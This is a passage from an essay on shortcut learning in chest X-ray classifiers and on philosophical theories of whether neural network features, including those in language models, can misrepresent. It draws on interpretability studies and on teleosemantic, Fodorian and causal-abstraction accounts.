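1. The rule catches 300 of the 320 cases, a true positive rate of 0.94.
2. It also raises a false alarm for 700 of the 1,680 healthy patients, a false positive rate of 0.42.
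3. If we pick a sick and a healthy patient at random, the chance that the sick one is from A and the healthy one from B is 0.547, and the rule then ranks them correctly. The chance that both are from the same hospital is 0.427. The rule can't separate them, and a tie counts as half.
4. The AUC is therefore 0.547 + 0.427/2 = 0.76.

| Scans in the test | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
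|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A third hospital, where every scan bears A's mark | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rule uses no information from the lungs, so it can't rank two patients from the same hospital. Its success comes entirely from comparing patients from different hospitals.

Much of the real network's success came from such comparisons too. Its AUC was 0.931 on the combined scans, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. The last two figures are still well above chance (0.5), so the network had learned more than which hospital a scan came from. Networks trained on scans from only one of these two hospitals couldn't use the hospital to predict pneumonia. They did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they trained, but worse at the other of the two, so the mix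 of hospitals wasn't the only problem.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital a scan came from, and it correctly identified 99.95 per cent of the NIH scans. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but removing them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent confidence.

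Another experiment varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. The researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the hospitals' own scans and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own scans and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia. But the experiment is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, since the training sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

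### The mark as evidence

A hospital's mark on a scan can be real evidence of disease, because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose 30 per cent of patients scanned at hospital A have pneumonia, and 2 per cent at hospital B. At every hospital, a faint shadow appears in 60 per cent of scans with pneumonia and 20 per cent of scans without it, so finding the shadow triples the odds of pneumonia. The probability rises to 56 per cent at hospital A and 6 per cent at hospital B. A radiologist who knew which hospital each patient came from could reasonably treat the same shadow differently.

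At the third hospital, every scan has A's mark, but perhaps only 1 per cent of patients have pneumonia. A patient whose scan shows the shadow then has a 3 per cent probability of pneumonia, but a network that treats the mark as it did in training will still output 56 per cent.

This network would overestimate everyone's risk, but it would still rank patients with the shadow above those without it, because the mark adds the same amount to every score. The network trained on very unequal hospitals in the experiment had a worse problem, because it also seemed to rank Indiana's patients less well. It may have learned less about lungs because the hospital already predicted so many of the labels. Or some Indiana scans may have looked more like Mount Sinai's than others did, which would have made the ranking less accurate.

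### Moving the marker

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) copied the methods of several recent COVID-19 detectors. One of its datasets combined 408 positive images, many taken from figures in scientific papers, with negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on scans from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian scans also did much worse on the first dataset than on their own.

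The researchers checked some other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also remained when the researchers counted a scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The researchers then altered the suspected cue directly. X-rays usually carry a small marker that shows which side is left or right, and its style differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

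The networks could probably also use real signs of disease. The researchers trained a separate system to redraw negative images to pass as positive. This system changed the markers and the edges of the images, but it also made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 can.

A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that how patients were positioned was correlated with COVID-19 in both of their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

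### Many networks that fit the same data

*Underspecification* means that many different networks perform about equally well on the training data and on new data from the same source, but behave differently once the data changes. The usual test on new data from the same source therefore gives no reason to choose one network over another.

For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public collections of X-rays. Two of the networks trained on scans from a Boston hospital had average AUCs of 0.872 and 0.875 on new scans from Boston. On scans from a Spanish hospital, the first scored 0.860 and the second 0.485, which is no better than guessing.

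Software had produced most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and two radiologists who checked some of the American labels often disagreed with them. But poor labels can't explain the difference between the two networks, because the Spanish images and labels were the same for both. The difference in design might explain it, but so might chance, because Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, and a second run of the same design could have turned out differently. The first network hadn't learned something that worked everywhere, since both scored about 0.5 on scans from Stanford.

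*AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* accepts underspecification as a correct term for such failures but calls shortcut learning a "more mechanistic explanation". Underspecification is about what the data leaves open, though, while shortcut learning is about what a network came to rely on.

A network can also learn a shortcut when the shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule. In the CoinRun levels, running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward. But in the combined data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a network could predict the labels better by using the hospital as well as the lungs than by using the lungs alone. Training therefore rewarded the shortcut, and more scans from the same two hospitals would not have changed that.

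Underspecification also matters for theories on which training gives the parts of a network their functions. The two Boston networks were trained on the same images and labels with the same objective, but evidently came to depend on different properties of the scans. We therefore have to determine a part's function from what it did to reduce errors in its particular network, not from the training data.

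### Whether newer models still do this

Many newer systems start from a *foundation model*, which is trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. Where a scan comes from still strongly affects what happens inside these models. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured how closely 153 pairs of models agreed about each of 2,500 chest X-rays. A scan's source dataset accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in agreement, and its medical findings for only 10 per cent.

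But a model can encode a scan's origin without using it in a diagnosis. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined 11 models of blood-cell images. A simple classifier could identify the scanner from the internal activity of every model. How well it did so had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much a model's performance fell on other datasets. However, the scanner was so easy to identify in all 11 models that there was little variation between them, which makes the low correlation weaker evidence. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) also distinguishes between encoding a scan's origin and using it, and measures each separately.

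In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a network that responds to writing on X-rays. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its *attention heads* determine how much weight each patch receives. In 62 per cent of 200 chest X-rays, one of the network's 144 heads concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text. When they replaced the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head gave it less attention in 79 per cent of the images. Further training on X-rays barely changed this behaviour.

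Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest conditions. Only 5 per cent of its predictions changed, and the changes were no more common in images where the head had attended to the corner. Switching off three suspect heads together gave the same pattern. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information and make up for the loss. But the classifier may just make little use of the text. A more direct test would be to change the text and check whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

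Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Removing information about the source.** A method called domain adversarial training removes information about a scan's source from a model's internal activity. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* warns that reducing such information doesn't guarantee fair results elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can't help with data like their first dataset. The source matched the diagnosis perfectly there, so removing one would remove the other.
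- **Adjusting for the scanner.** The blood-cell study found that part of the scanner's effect was a constant shift in the model's internal values, which rescaling those values corrects. Adjustments don't always succeed, and scanner effects in brain scans have survived attempts to remove them.
- **Training on edited images.** *RoentMod* adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and keeps the patient's other features. The edited images showed that some networks were using signs of one disease to diagnose another. Adding such images to the training data removed this shortcut.

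The problem persists, and many studies wouldn't detect it. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm testing on independent outside data in only 173 of 705 studies. Hiding parts of an image can help, but *Mask of Truth* reports that this exposed shortcuts in chest X-rays and missed them in glaucoma detection. A network may also rely on the right part of an image but use the wrong feature in it.

### Three standards of error

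We can judge the classifier by its training labels, by the patient's condition or by what its users need. These standards often agree, but not always. At Mount Sinai, a scan was labelled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network that predicted these labels perfectly would make no errors by the first standard, but it would be wrong about every patient whose report mentioned pneumonia and who didn't have it.

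A network can also be right about the label and the disease and still be of little use. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a *pneumothorax*, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) calls the drain a typical shortcut for detecting the condition. A network that relied on drains would find patients whom doctors had already treated. Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss untreated patients in an emergency department, where detection would matter most. The network might still do well in tests at other hospitals, because they use drains too.

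### Functions that come from use

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several accounts of how artefacts get their functions, from designers' intentions to a history of use. These accounts mostly agree that the function of the classifier as a whole is to detect pneumonia, because people built it and use it for that purpose. It is therefore wrong when it reports pneumonia in a healthy patient. The report's content comes from people, as does the content of the coin-accepting state in Dennett's drinks machine.

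It is harder to say what the classifier's internal features represent. Suppose the network contains a feature, H, which is active whenever a scan bears hospital A's mark and which raises the predicted risk of pneumonia. Nobody designed H, but if training gives features functions, as Butlin holds, H's function is to do whatever led training to preserve it. H reduced errors by tracking the mark, and this worked because A's patients were more likely to have pneumonia. As with Dretske's bacterium, the training history is consistent with H representing either *A's mark is present* or *pneumonia is present*.

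H was a poor sign of pneumonia even in training, since 700 of A's 1,000 patients didn't have it. If H represents *pneumonia is present*, it was false for those 700. Millikan's theory allows for that many false alarms. But H only adds to a score that also depends on the lungs, so a better candidate for what it represents may be *this patient belongs to a high-risk group*. That was true of A's patients. If only 1 per cent of patients at the third hospital have pneumonia, it is false there, and on this reading H misrepresents once the network is moved.

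*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes replacing functions that come from training with *deployment functions*, which come from people's purposes. It requires a theory of function in AI to allow parts to malfunction, allow states to misrepresent, and suit researchers' purposes in attributing contents to those states. According to the paper, functions from training meet the first two requirements but not the third, because researchers usually want to explain how a network performs in its current use. Cummins's functions fail the first, since they describe what a part does but not what it *should* do. Deployment functions are supposed to meet all three, because people's purposes set a standard that the system and its parts can fail to reach.

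The paper answers a doubt Hurshman raised in 2024. An engineer who puts a float in a fuel gauge believes and intends that it will follow the fuel level. The engineers who train an opaque network have no such beliefs about its parts, and may not know that H exists. Hurshman concludes that the parts of such networks have no functions derived from anyone's intentions. They could still have functions of other kinds. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), for example, describes networks as organised components that perform specific functions, and explains what a network can do by how those components work together.

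The reply to Hurshman is that makers can give a part a function without knowing about the part, as the Romans did with the minerals that made their concrete last in seawater. But the Romans would presumably have been glad to learn about the minerals, whereas a hospital that learned about H would want it removed. It is less natural to say that people's intentions give a part its function when the part works in a way they would reject. The paper's definition doesn't require that the makers would accept how the part works, so it doesn't exclude H on these grounds.

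### Whether the feature misrepresents disease

Under the paper's definition, H has the function of doing whatever contributes to what people use the system for. When people use the classifier on scans from A and B together, H helps rank sick patients above healthy ones by carrying information about the mark, and thereby about the risk of pneumonia. The definition doesn't determine whether H's function is to carry information about the mark or about the risk, so the problem with the bacterium remains.

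At the third hospital, H is active for every patient, so it contributes nothing to separating the sick from the healthy, and the definition seems to give it no function there. If it has no function, it can't misrepresent disease by failing to perform one, even though it responds to the mark and serves its users badly.

The paper could reply that H still has a function because it fails to make its characteristic contribution. But H makes that contribution only at A and B. If other copies of the classifier are still in use there, perhaps they set the standard. If only the third hospital uses the classifier, the standard would have to come from how H helped in the past. That would bring back the kind of history that the paper's account was meant to avoid.

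The requirement to suit researchers' purposes doesn't clearly favour *pneumonia* either. An engineer who wants to predict where the classifier will fail needs to know that H responds to the mark. Calling H a false representation of pneumonia doesn't help the engineer predict failure at the third hospital unless the engineer also knows what activates H. The connection with disease does help to explain why training preserved a feature that responds to the mark.

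Real features may be less closely connected with disease than H is. The head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found already attended to the corners of X-rays in a network that had been trained only on general images, not to diagnose patients. Its earlier function, if it had one, may have been to pick out patches with strong contrast. Further training on X-rays could have given it a new function if attending to the text in the corners helped to predict disease. But if the classifier doesn't use the text, the head doesn't have the function of indicating disease on either account, so it isn't misrepresenting disease when it attends to a hospital's stamp.

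## A network's horse feature and a cow at night

Engineers often learn that a classifier depends on a hospital's stamp only after it has failed somewhere else. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to discover such dependencies by looking inside a trained network for the parts and processes that produce its outputs. They usually describe a network in terms of features and name each feature after whatever seems to activate it, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge.

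Suppose a network trained on photographs has a feature that becomes active for almost every picture of a horse, and also for a picture of a cow in a dark field. This may be a horse feature that misrepresents the cow as a horse, or a horse-or-night-cow feature that is working properly. If the network removes noise from pictures, it may add a mane to the cow. The target is presumably horses, and the cue is probably an outline that horses share with badly lit cows, so in the dark the cue can be present without the target.

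### What a correlation can show

Researchers often name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it and looking for a description that fits them. An invented test on 1,000 photographs illustrates how this method treats errors.

| What is in the photograph | Photographs | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| A horse | 100 | 95 |
| A cow at night | 20 | 15 |
| Anything else | 880 | 0 |

The label "horse" doesn't match the feature's activity in 20 photographs, because the feature missed five horses and responded to 15 cows. The label "horse or cow at night" has only ten mismatches, so a researcher who wants the best fit will choose it. Replacing "cow at night" with a description of just those 15 cows (side-on, no visible horns) would improve the fit further, and a similar description could exclude the five missed horses. The rule of choosing the best fit turns every error into part of the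 feature's meaning, which is the disjunction problem again. Testing a million photographs would give more exact proportions but wouldn't change the rule.

An error can also look like a feature with several meanings. Interpretability researchers call a neuron or feature *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the common explanation that networks spread each feature across many neurons, so each neuron contributes to several features. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better way to divide up the network's activity, so that horses and cows activate different features.

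A search for a finer feature will succeed only if the network distinguishes the dark cow from a horse somewhere. We could check whether later layers process the two differently. If they do, the neuron probably serves two functions. If they process the two exactly alike, there is no finer feature, and the network either misrepresents the cow as a horse or has a state that represents both animals. Correlations between the feature and the photographs are the same in both cases.

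### Whether a feature can be wrong at all

According to teleosemantics, training gave the feature the function of indicating horses, and it fails to perform that function when it responds to a cow. Several objections to this answer apply to networks in particular.

Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve its output, which need not make any single part a good detector of anything. For example, one part might respond to horses, cows at night and submarines, a second to horses, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, and a third to horses, cows at night and the back legs of tarantulas. Only a horse activates all three, so together they recognise horses perfectly. It would be odd to say that the first part makes an error whenever it responds to a submarine. So before we say that a feature misrepresents a cow at night as a horse, we need evidence that the rest of the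 network uses that feature, on its own, as a sign of a horse.

A more radical objection is that only predictions can be wrong. Someone who takes a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when a torch lights it up, and is surprised to see a cow. But someone who thinks a plain brown coat and black and white patches are equally likely is not surprised by either, and "horse or cow at night" describes that person's state accurately. On this view, once we know every prediction a state leads to, there is no further question about whether the state itself was right.

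This gives us a useful test for a network that makes many predictions, such as the picture-cleaning network, which in effect predicts a mane when it adds one. The test is less useful for a classifier that outputs a single word. The objection also assumes that we know what the predictions are about. A state that predicts a mane has to represent manes specifically, rather than anything that activates it, so the same problem arises for the predictions. Buckner's theory avoids this by letting the system compare its prediction with what it senses next. But a network that has finished training often gets no such correction, even if it could make use of one.

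An engineer may reply, as with the hospital's mark, that we need to know only which inputs activate the feature and what the feature causes. That is enough for inputs the engineer has already tested and for many repairs, such as adding pictures of cows at night to the training data. The idea of error becomes useful when someone wants to explain the network's wrong answer by finding a wrong state inside it, because they then need a way to tell which states are wrong.

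### Errors that depend on correct responses

Fodor's solution, on which the wrong causes of a state depend on the right ones, amounts to a pair of conditions that we could try to test in a network. In Mendelovici's statement, a state R represents horses if horses cause R in a law-like way and, for anything else T that causes R,

1. T would not cause R unless horses did, and
2. horses would cause R even if T did not.

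Night cows activate the feature only because horses do, whereas horses would activate it even if night cows didn't. Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*. On his theory, the feature therefore represents horses, and its response to the cow is an error. A 1990 version adds that horses must actually have caused some of the feature's activations.

We can break one of the links in a network, whereas in an animal we can usually only imagine what would happen if it were broken. To test the second condition, we could train the network further on labelled pictures of cows at night until they no longer activated the feature, then check whether horses still did. The network would probably pass, since it could learn to use horns or the shape of the head to tell cows from horses. To test the first condition, we would go back to the original network, train it until horses no longer activated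 the feature, and show it the cow.

The result of the second experiment would depend on how the training broke the link between horses and the feature. If the training stopped the feature from responding to the outline that both animals share, the cow would stop activating it too, as Fodor's theory requires. If the training instead made the network suppress the feature whenever a mane is visible, horses would no longer activate it but the cow still would. Both changes break the link from horses, so the theory needs a reason to prefer one of them. We could prefer the smaller change, but a small change to the network's weights can have a large effect on its behaviour. An experimenter would therefore face Cummins's objection about mice and shrews in practice.

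The horse's outline raises the same problem as the mousey look. A cardboard cut-out with that outline could activate the feature even if real horses did not for some other reason. Under Fodor's conditions, the feature may therefore represent the outline, in which case its responses to the cut-out and the cow would not be errors. A result that favoured *horse* over *horse or night cow* would not rule this out.

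We could instead train two new networks, one without pictures of horses and one without pictures of cows at night. The feature would probably form only in the second. That would be a clear asymmetry in how the feature came about, but Fodor's theory is about how the links depend on one another in the system as it is. We would also have to say what makes features in two networks the same feature.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

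Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many philosophers accept into experiments. She divides a network at some layer. The earlier part turns an input s into a pattern of activity h(s), and the later part turns that activity into an output. For h(s) to represent a property Z, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, three criteria should hold.

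| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about Z | Train a probe to predict Z from the activity, then test it on new inputs |
| Use | The network uses that information to perform its task | Reduce the information about Z, leave other information alone, and see whether the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | The activity can be wrong about Z | Move the activity toward the true value of Z, leave other information alone, and see whether a bad output improves |

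The first test relies on a result from information theory. The information that the activity carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activity. A probe's average error, measured in the standard way, can't be lower than H(Z | h). So if the error is small, the remaining uncertainty must be small too, and the activity must carry information about Z.

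The second test changes the activity, because a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information. The output must then get worse in the way we would expect. For example, a network that has to continue "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the activity represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50 per cent. If the network instead switches to "was" and "were" in the same proportions, the experiment has disturbed something else.

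For the third test, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests this by changing BERT's activity so that probes for parts of speech predict "noun", while probes for other properties predict the same things as before. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the explanation.

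We can do the same with the cow by moving the activity away from "horse" and toward "cow". If the network's answer changes from "horse" to "cow", the activity misrepresented the animal's species. This conclusion depends on choosing species as the property. If we had chosen *horse or cow at night*, the activity would already have had the right value. The task gives us a reason to choose species, since a network that has to name animals needs to distinguish cows from horses. Harding stipulates the task and doesn't try to derive it from facts about the network alone.

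The third test can also count uncertainty as error. Suppose four out of five animals with this dim outline are horses, and probes read the activity as an 80 per cent chance of a horse and 20 per cent of a cow, which matches those frequencies. Moving the activity toward "cow" would still improve the answer for this picture of a cow, so by Harding's definition the activity misrepresented the animal. Someone who thinks only predictions can be wrong would say the network made a reasonable guess.

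Harding points out that a representation can be incorrect even when the earlier part of the network works properly, because the inputs have changed. She adds that theories like Neander's usually deny that these are misrepresentations. Her test therefore doesn't settle whether the mayfly on the road misrepresents anything, but it can show whether an internal state is responsible for a bad output. In practice the evidence comes in degrees, because nobody can check every probe that might match the way the network reads its own activity, or every other property that an intervention might disturb.

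### A simple circuit and an exact one

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, approaches error by comparing a network with a simpler model of what it does. Its example is a task psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. They show two pairs of items and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. A simple circuit can solve the task in three steps.

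1. B₁ records whether the first two things are the same.
2. B₂ records whether the last two are the same.
3. The output is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

The circuit is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the circuit. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the circuit, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the circuit, and τ translates the network's states into the circuit's. If we force the part of the network that matches B₂ into its "different" state, the network should give the same answer as the circuit with B₂ set to "different". Geiger and colleagues found earlier that a trained network matches this circuit, provided they rotated the axes along which they measured its activity.

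A representation in the network gets its meaning from the part of the circuit that it matches. The paper's hypothetical network, which seemed to misrepresent two different inputs as the same, matches this circuit except for that one pair. But it perfectly matches a second circuit, identical to the first except that its B₂ makes an exception for the pair, and under that circuit the network makes no error. The network therefore misrepresents the pair only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler circuit, although it fits less well. Similarly, a feature that responds to horses and to a cow at night misrepresents the cow only if we have a reason to prefer the meaning "horse" to the better-fitting "horse or cow at night".

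One possible reason is that a larger system treats the odd response as a mistake and tends to correct it, as in Buckner's theory. Another is that simpler models may predict better. If the simple circuit describes what a child is doing, a child who succeeds with shapes and faces, and who can tell up from down, should also succeed with arrows. A list of exceptions doesn't support that prediction. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating variables of this kind in networks helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

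We need some reason of this kind, because fit alone rules out almost nothing. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it, if the translation between them can be as complicated as we like. Most researchers allow only linear translations, partly because later layers can easily use information that is encoded linearly.

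The label "horse" won't always predict the network's behaviour best. If donkeys and deer at night also activate the feature, "anything with a horse-like outline" predicts better than either of the other labels and is about as simple as "horse". Under that label, the network made no mistake about the cow. A preference for simple models rules out labels with long lists of exceptions, but it doesn't determine whether the feature represents the target (horses) or the cue (a horse-like outline).

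### When a label fits only one dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned against naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT often seemed to share one simple theme, but when the researchers took sentences from another collection of text, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. Directions in the model's activity, which combine many neurons, could mislead in the same way. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activity and partly to the narrow part of English that any collection of text covers.

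Our feature would look like a perfect horse feature in daylight photographs from a riding school, and like a cow feature in photographs of a dairy farm at night. Neither label is a good summary of what activates it, and a researcher with only one of the collections would see no sign of this. "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing a label on several datasets. That would expose the problem, but we still wouldn't know which responses were errors.

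Later work has found that some ways of checking labels are weaker than they seem. Researchers now often use a language model to describe a feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that these scores can be high even for random structure. They also cite cases where a probe accurately detects a concept, but changing the model's activity along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour.

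Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. Observation can show that a feature is correlated with horses. Intervention can show that changing the feature changes the output, on the inputs tested. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened for one particular picture if the feature had been different, and it is much harder to establish. They hold that descriptions and ordinary interventions cannot determine exactly what a feature means.

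They also explain why some concepts can't be separated. If the sentiment of a text always changes together with its topic in the available data, a method that learns from those changes can't determine which one a feature stands for. Separating them requires finding or making data in which only one changes, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. With such data, we could tell whether our feature responds to horses in general or to their outlines. But we have already separated horses from cows at night, and that didn't settle the dispute about the cow.

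Part of the difficulty may come from expecting a single list of true features. *Sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for finding features, divide a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the settings, they find a few broad components or many narrow ones, so they might find one feature for all horses or several for different kinds of horse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that either division has to be the true one, since biologists also describe an organism at several levels and choose among them according to what they want to explain. If they are right, the same network activity in response to a cow at night might be correct when described as a broad "large farm animal" feature and wrong when described as a narrow "horse" feature.

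### Horses and the word "horse"

A network trained on photographs at least receives light that came from horses, while a *large language model* trained only on text receives only words. Researchers have found features in such models and named them after things in the world, but it is unclear whether a "horse" feature is about horses or only about how people use the word "horse".

If the feature also responds to "stallion", or to a sentence about a rider and a saddle that never mentions a horse, it is not about the word "horse" alone. But it could still be about a pattern in text, such as the set of contexts in which people use horse-related words. This pattern is closely connected to horses, since horses are the main reason people write such sentences.

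Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text learns only the patterns in that text. They imagined two people on separate islands exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and answers one of them itself. Its replies about coconuts look sensible, but they argue that it doesn't know what its messages mean because it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

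*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) replies that language models can represent the world, using a broadly teleosemantic theory. On their account, an internal state needs a causal or informational link to what it represents, and a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. They think the link is easy to find, because the world affects what people write and the model learns from their writing. Most of us know of enriched uranium only through other people, yet we can still think about it.

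The function is harder, because the first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and argue that some states also have an ultimate function that involves the world. Their main evidence is the later training that companies use to make chatbots helpful and accurate. In their simplified example,

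1. people compare pairs of answers and choose the one that is more factually accurate;
2. an algorithm makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely;
3. this strengthens internal states that help to produce accurate answers;
4. those states therefore have the function of carrying information about the facts, and they misrepresent when they get the facts wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously about the first stage of training. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, and it developed internal states from which researchers could read the board position. When Nanda and colleagues changed the state for one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board,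 because tracking it made the moves easier to predict. They expect this to happen with ordinary text only in limited domains.

The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these states, as Harding's second criterion requires. It is weaker evidence that the states are about a board rather than the record of moves, because the moves in Othello determine the position. A state that summarises the moves in the right way will match the board position even if nobody set up a physical board. Sentences about horses don't determine the facts about horses, so what an ordinary text says about them can differ from the facts.

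### What training selected for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) replies directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière, accepting their kind of theory but disputing what the training selected. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's features represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of the model's answers. It adds that a system might not need to represent the world to have some abilities that matter in the world, including understanding.

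The disagreement about fine-tuning is about the people in step 1 above, who can choose the more accurate answer only by choosing the one they believe to be more accurate. If they all share a false belief about what horses eat, they will approve of the false answer, and training will strengthen the states that lead to it. The frog's history was different, because a pellet would not have fed the frog even if the frog had "approved" of it.

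Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the facts still help to explain the approval. People usually believe that horses eat grass because horses do eat grass. The fact, the belief and the approval are all part of the causal chain that strengthened the model's states, so choosing between them is like the choice in Neander's antelope example. Someone who follows Millikan and asks what made the states useful must also say whom they were useful to. For example, a company that sells a chatbot may need answers that satisfy its customers, while the customers need true answers.

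Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to the comparison with animals. Teleosemantics, on this view, became credible by explaining creatures that selection had shaped for feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for adequate language, and their history connects them with the world only through human raters. This does show a difference from the frog, but it doesn't clearly show that an indirect connection can't give a state content, since people's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, goes further and argues that a model directly represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers construct.

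The claim about word statistics is most convincing for simpler systems. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory like Millikan's to an algorithm that assigns each word a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Mallory argues that an embedding, like a bee's dance, both describes something and directs a response, and that it describes facts about the contexts in which the word appears. The embedding of "horse" would then be wrong if it misrepresented the contexts in which the word usually appears, but it couldn't be wrong about horses. Differences between embeddings also match differences in what they represent, much as a change in a bee's dance matches a change in the nectar's location. Mallory distinguishes an embedding's content from the contents of its features, so this account of a whole embedding doesn't by itself establish what a horse feature in a larger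 model represents.

### A map of the world or of the text

Some researchers base the claim about the world on structure instead of causes. Two structures *correspond* if we can match their members so that relations among the first preserve relations among the second. On a map, for example, the dots for nearby towns are close together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes several such correspondences in language models. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words such as "violet" and "turquoise" tend to produce more similar activity in models trained on text when the colours they name are more similar. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in a model's activity along which events lie roughly in order of date.

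Williams warns that correspondences are easy to find. The distances among patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among some asteroids, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids. A more serious possibility is that a network's activity matches colours only because it matches the use of colour words, which in turn matches the colours. Likewise, the network's activity for "horse" and "donkey" could be similar because the animals are alike or only because people write similar sentences about them.

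On Williams's account, a correspondence can therefore give a state content only if the system exploits it. This first requires later processing to respond to the internal relations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found a promising case. When a model answered that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, certain layers added a particular vector, a list of numbers, to its activity. The researchers added the same vector at the same stage while the model was processing other countries. "China" then led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the result suggests that the model sometimes uses a relation between countries and capitals that is much the same across countries.

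The second requirement is that the correspondence helps to explain the system's success. Whether it does depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, and for a while most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word. Williams, following Shea, uses training to decide which task the model has. The first stage of training rewards the most likely word. Fine-tuning instead uses people's preferences among answers, and so supports a different description of the task.

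We can extend the example to after the news has spread and compare what content each theory might give the state behind the model's answer.

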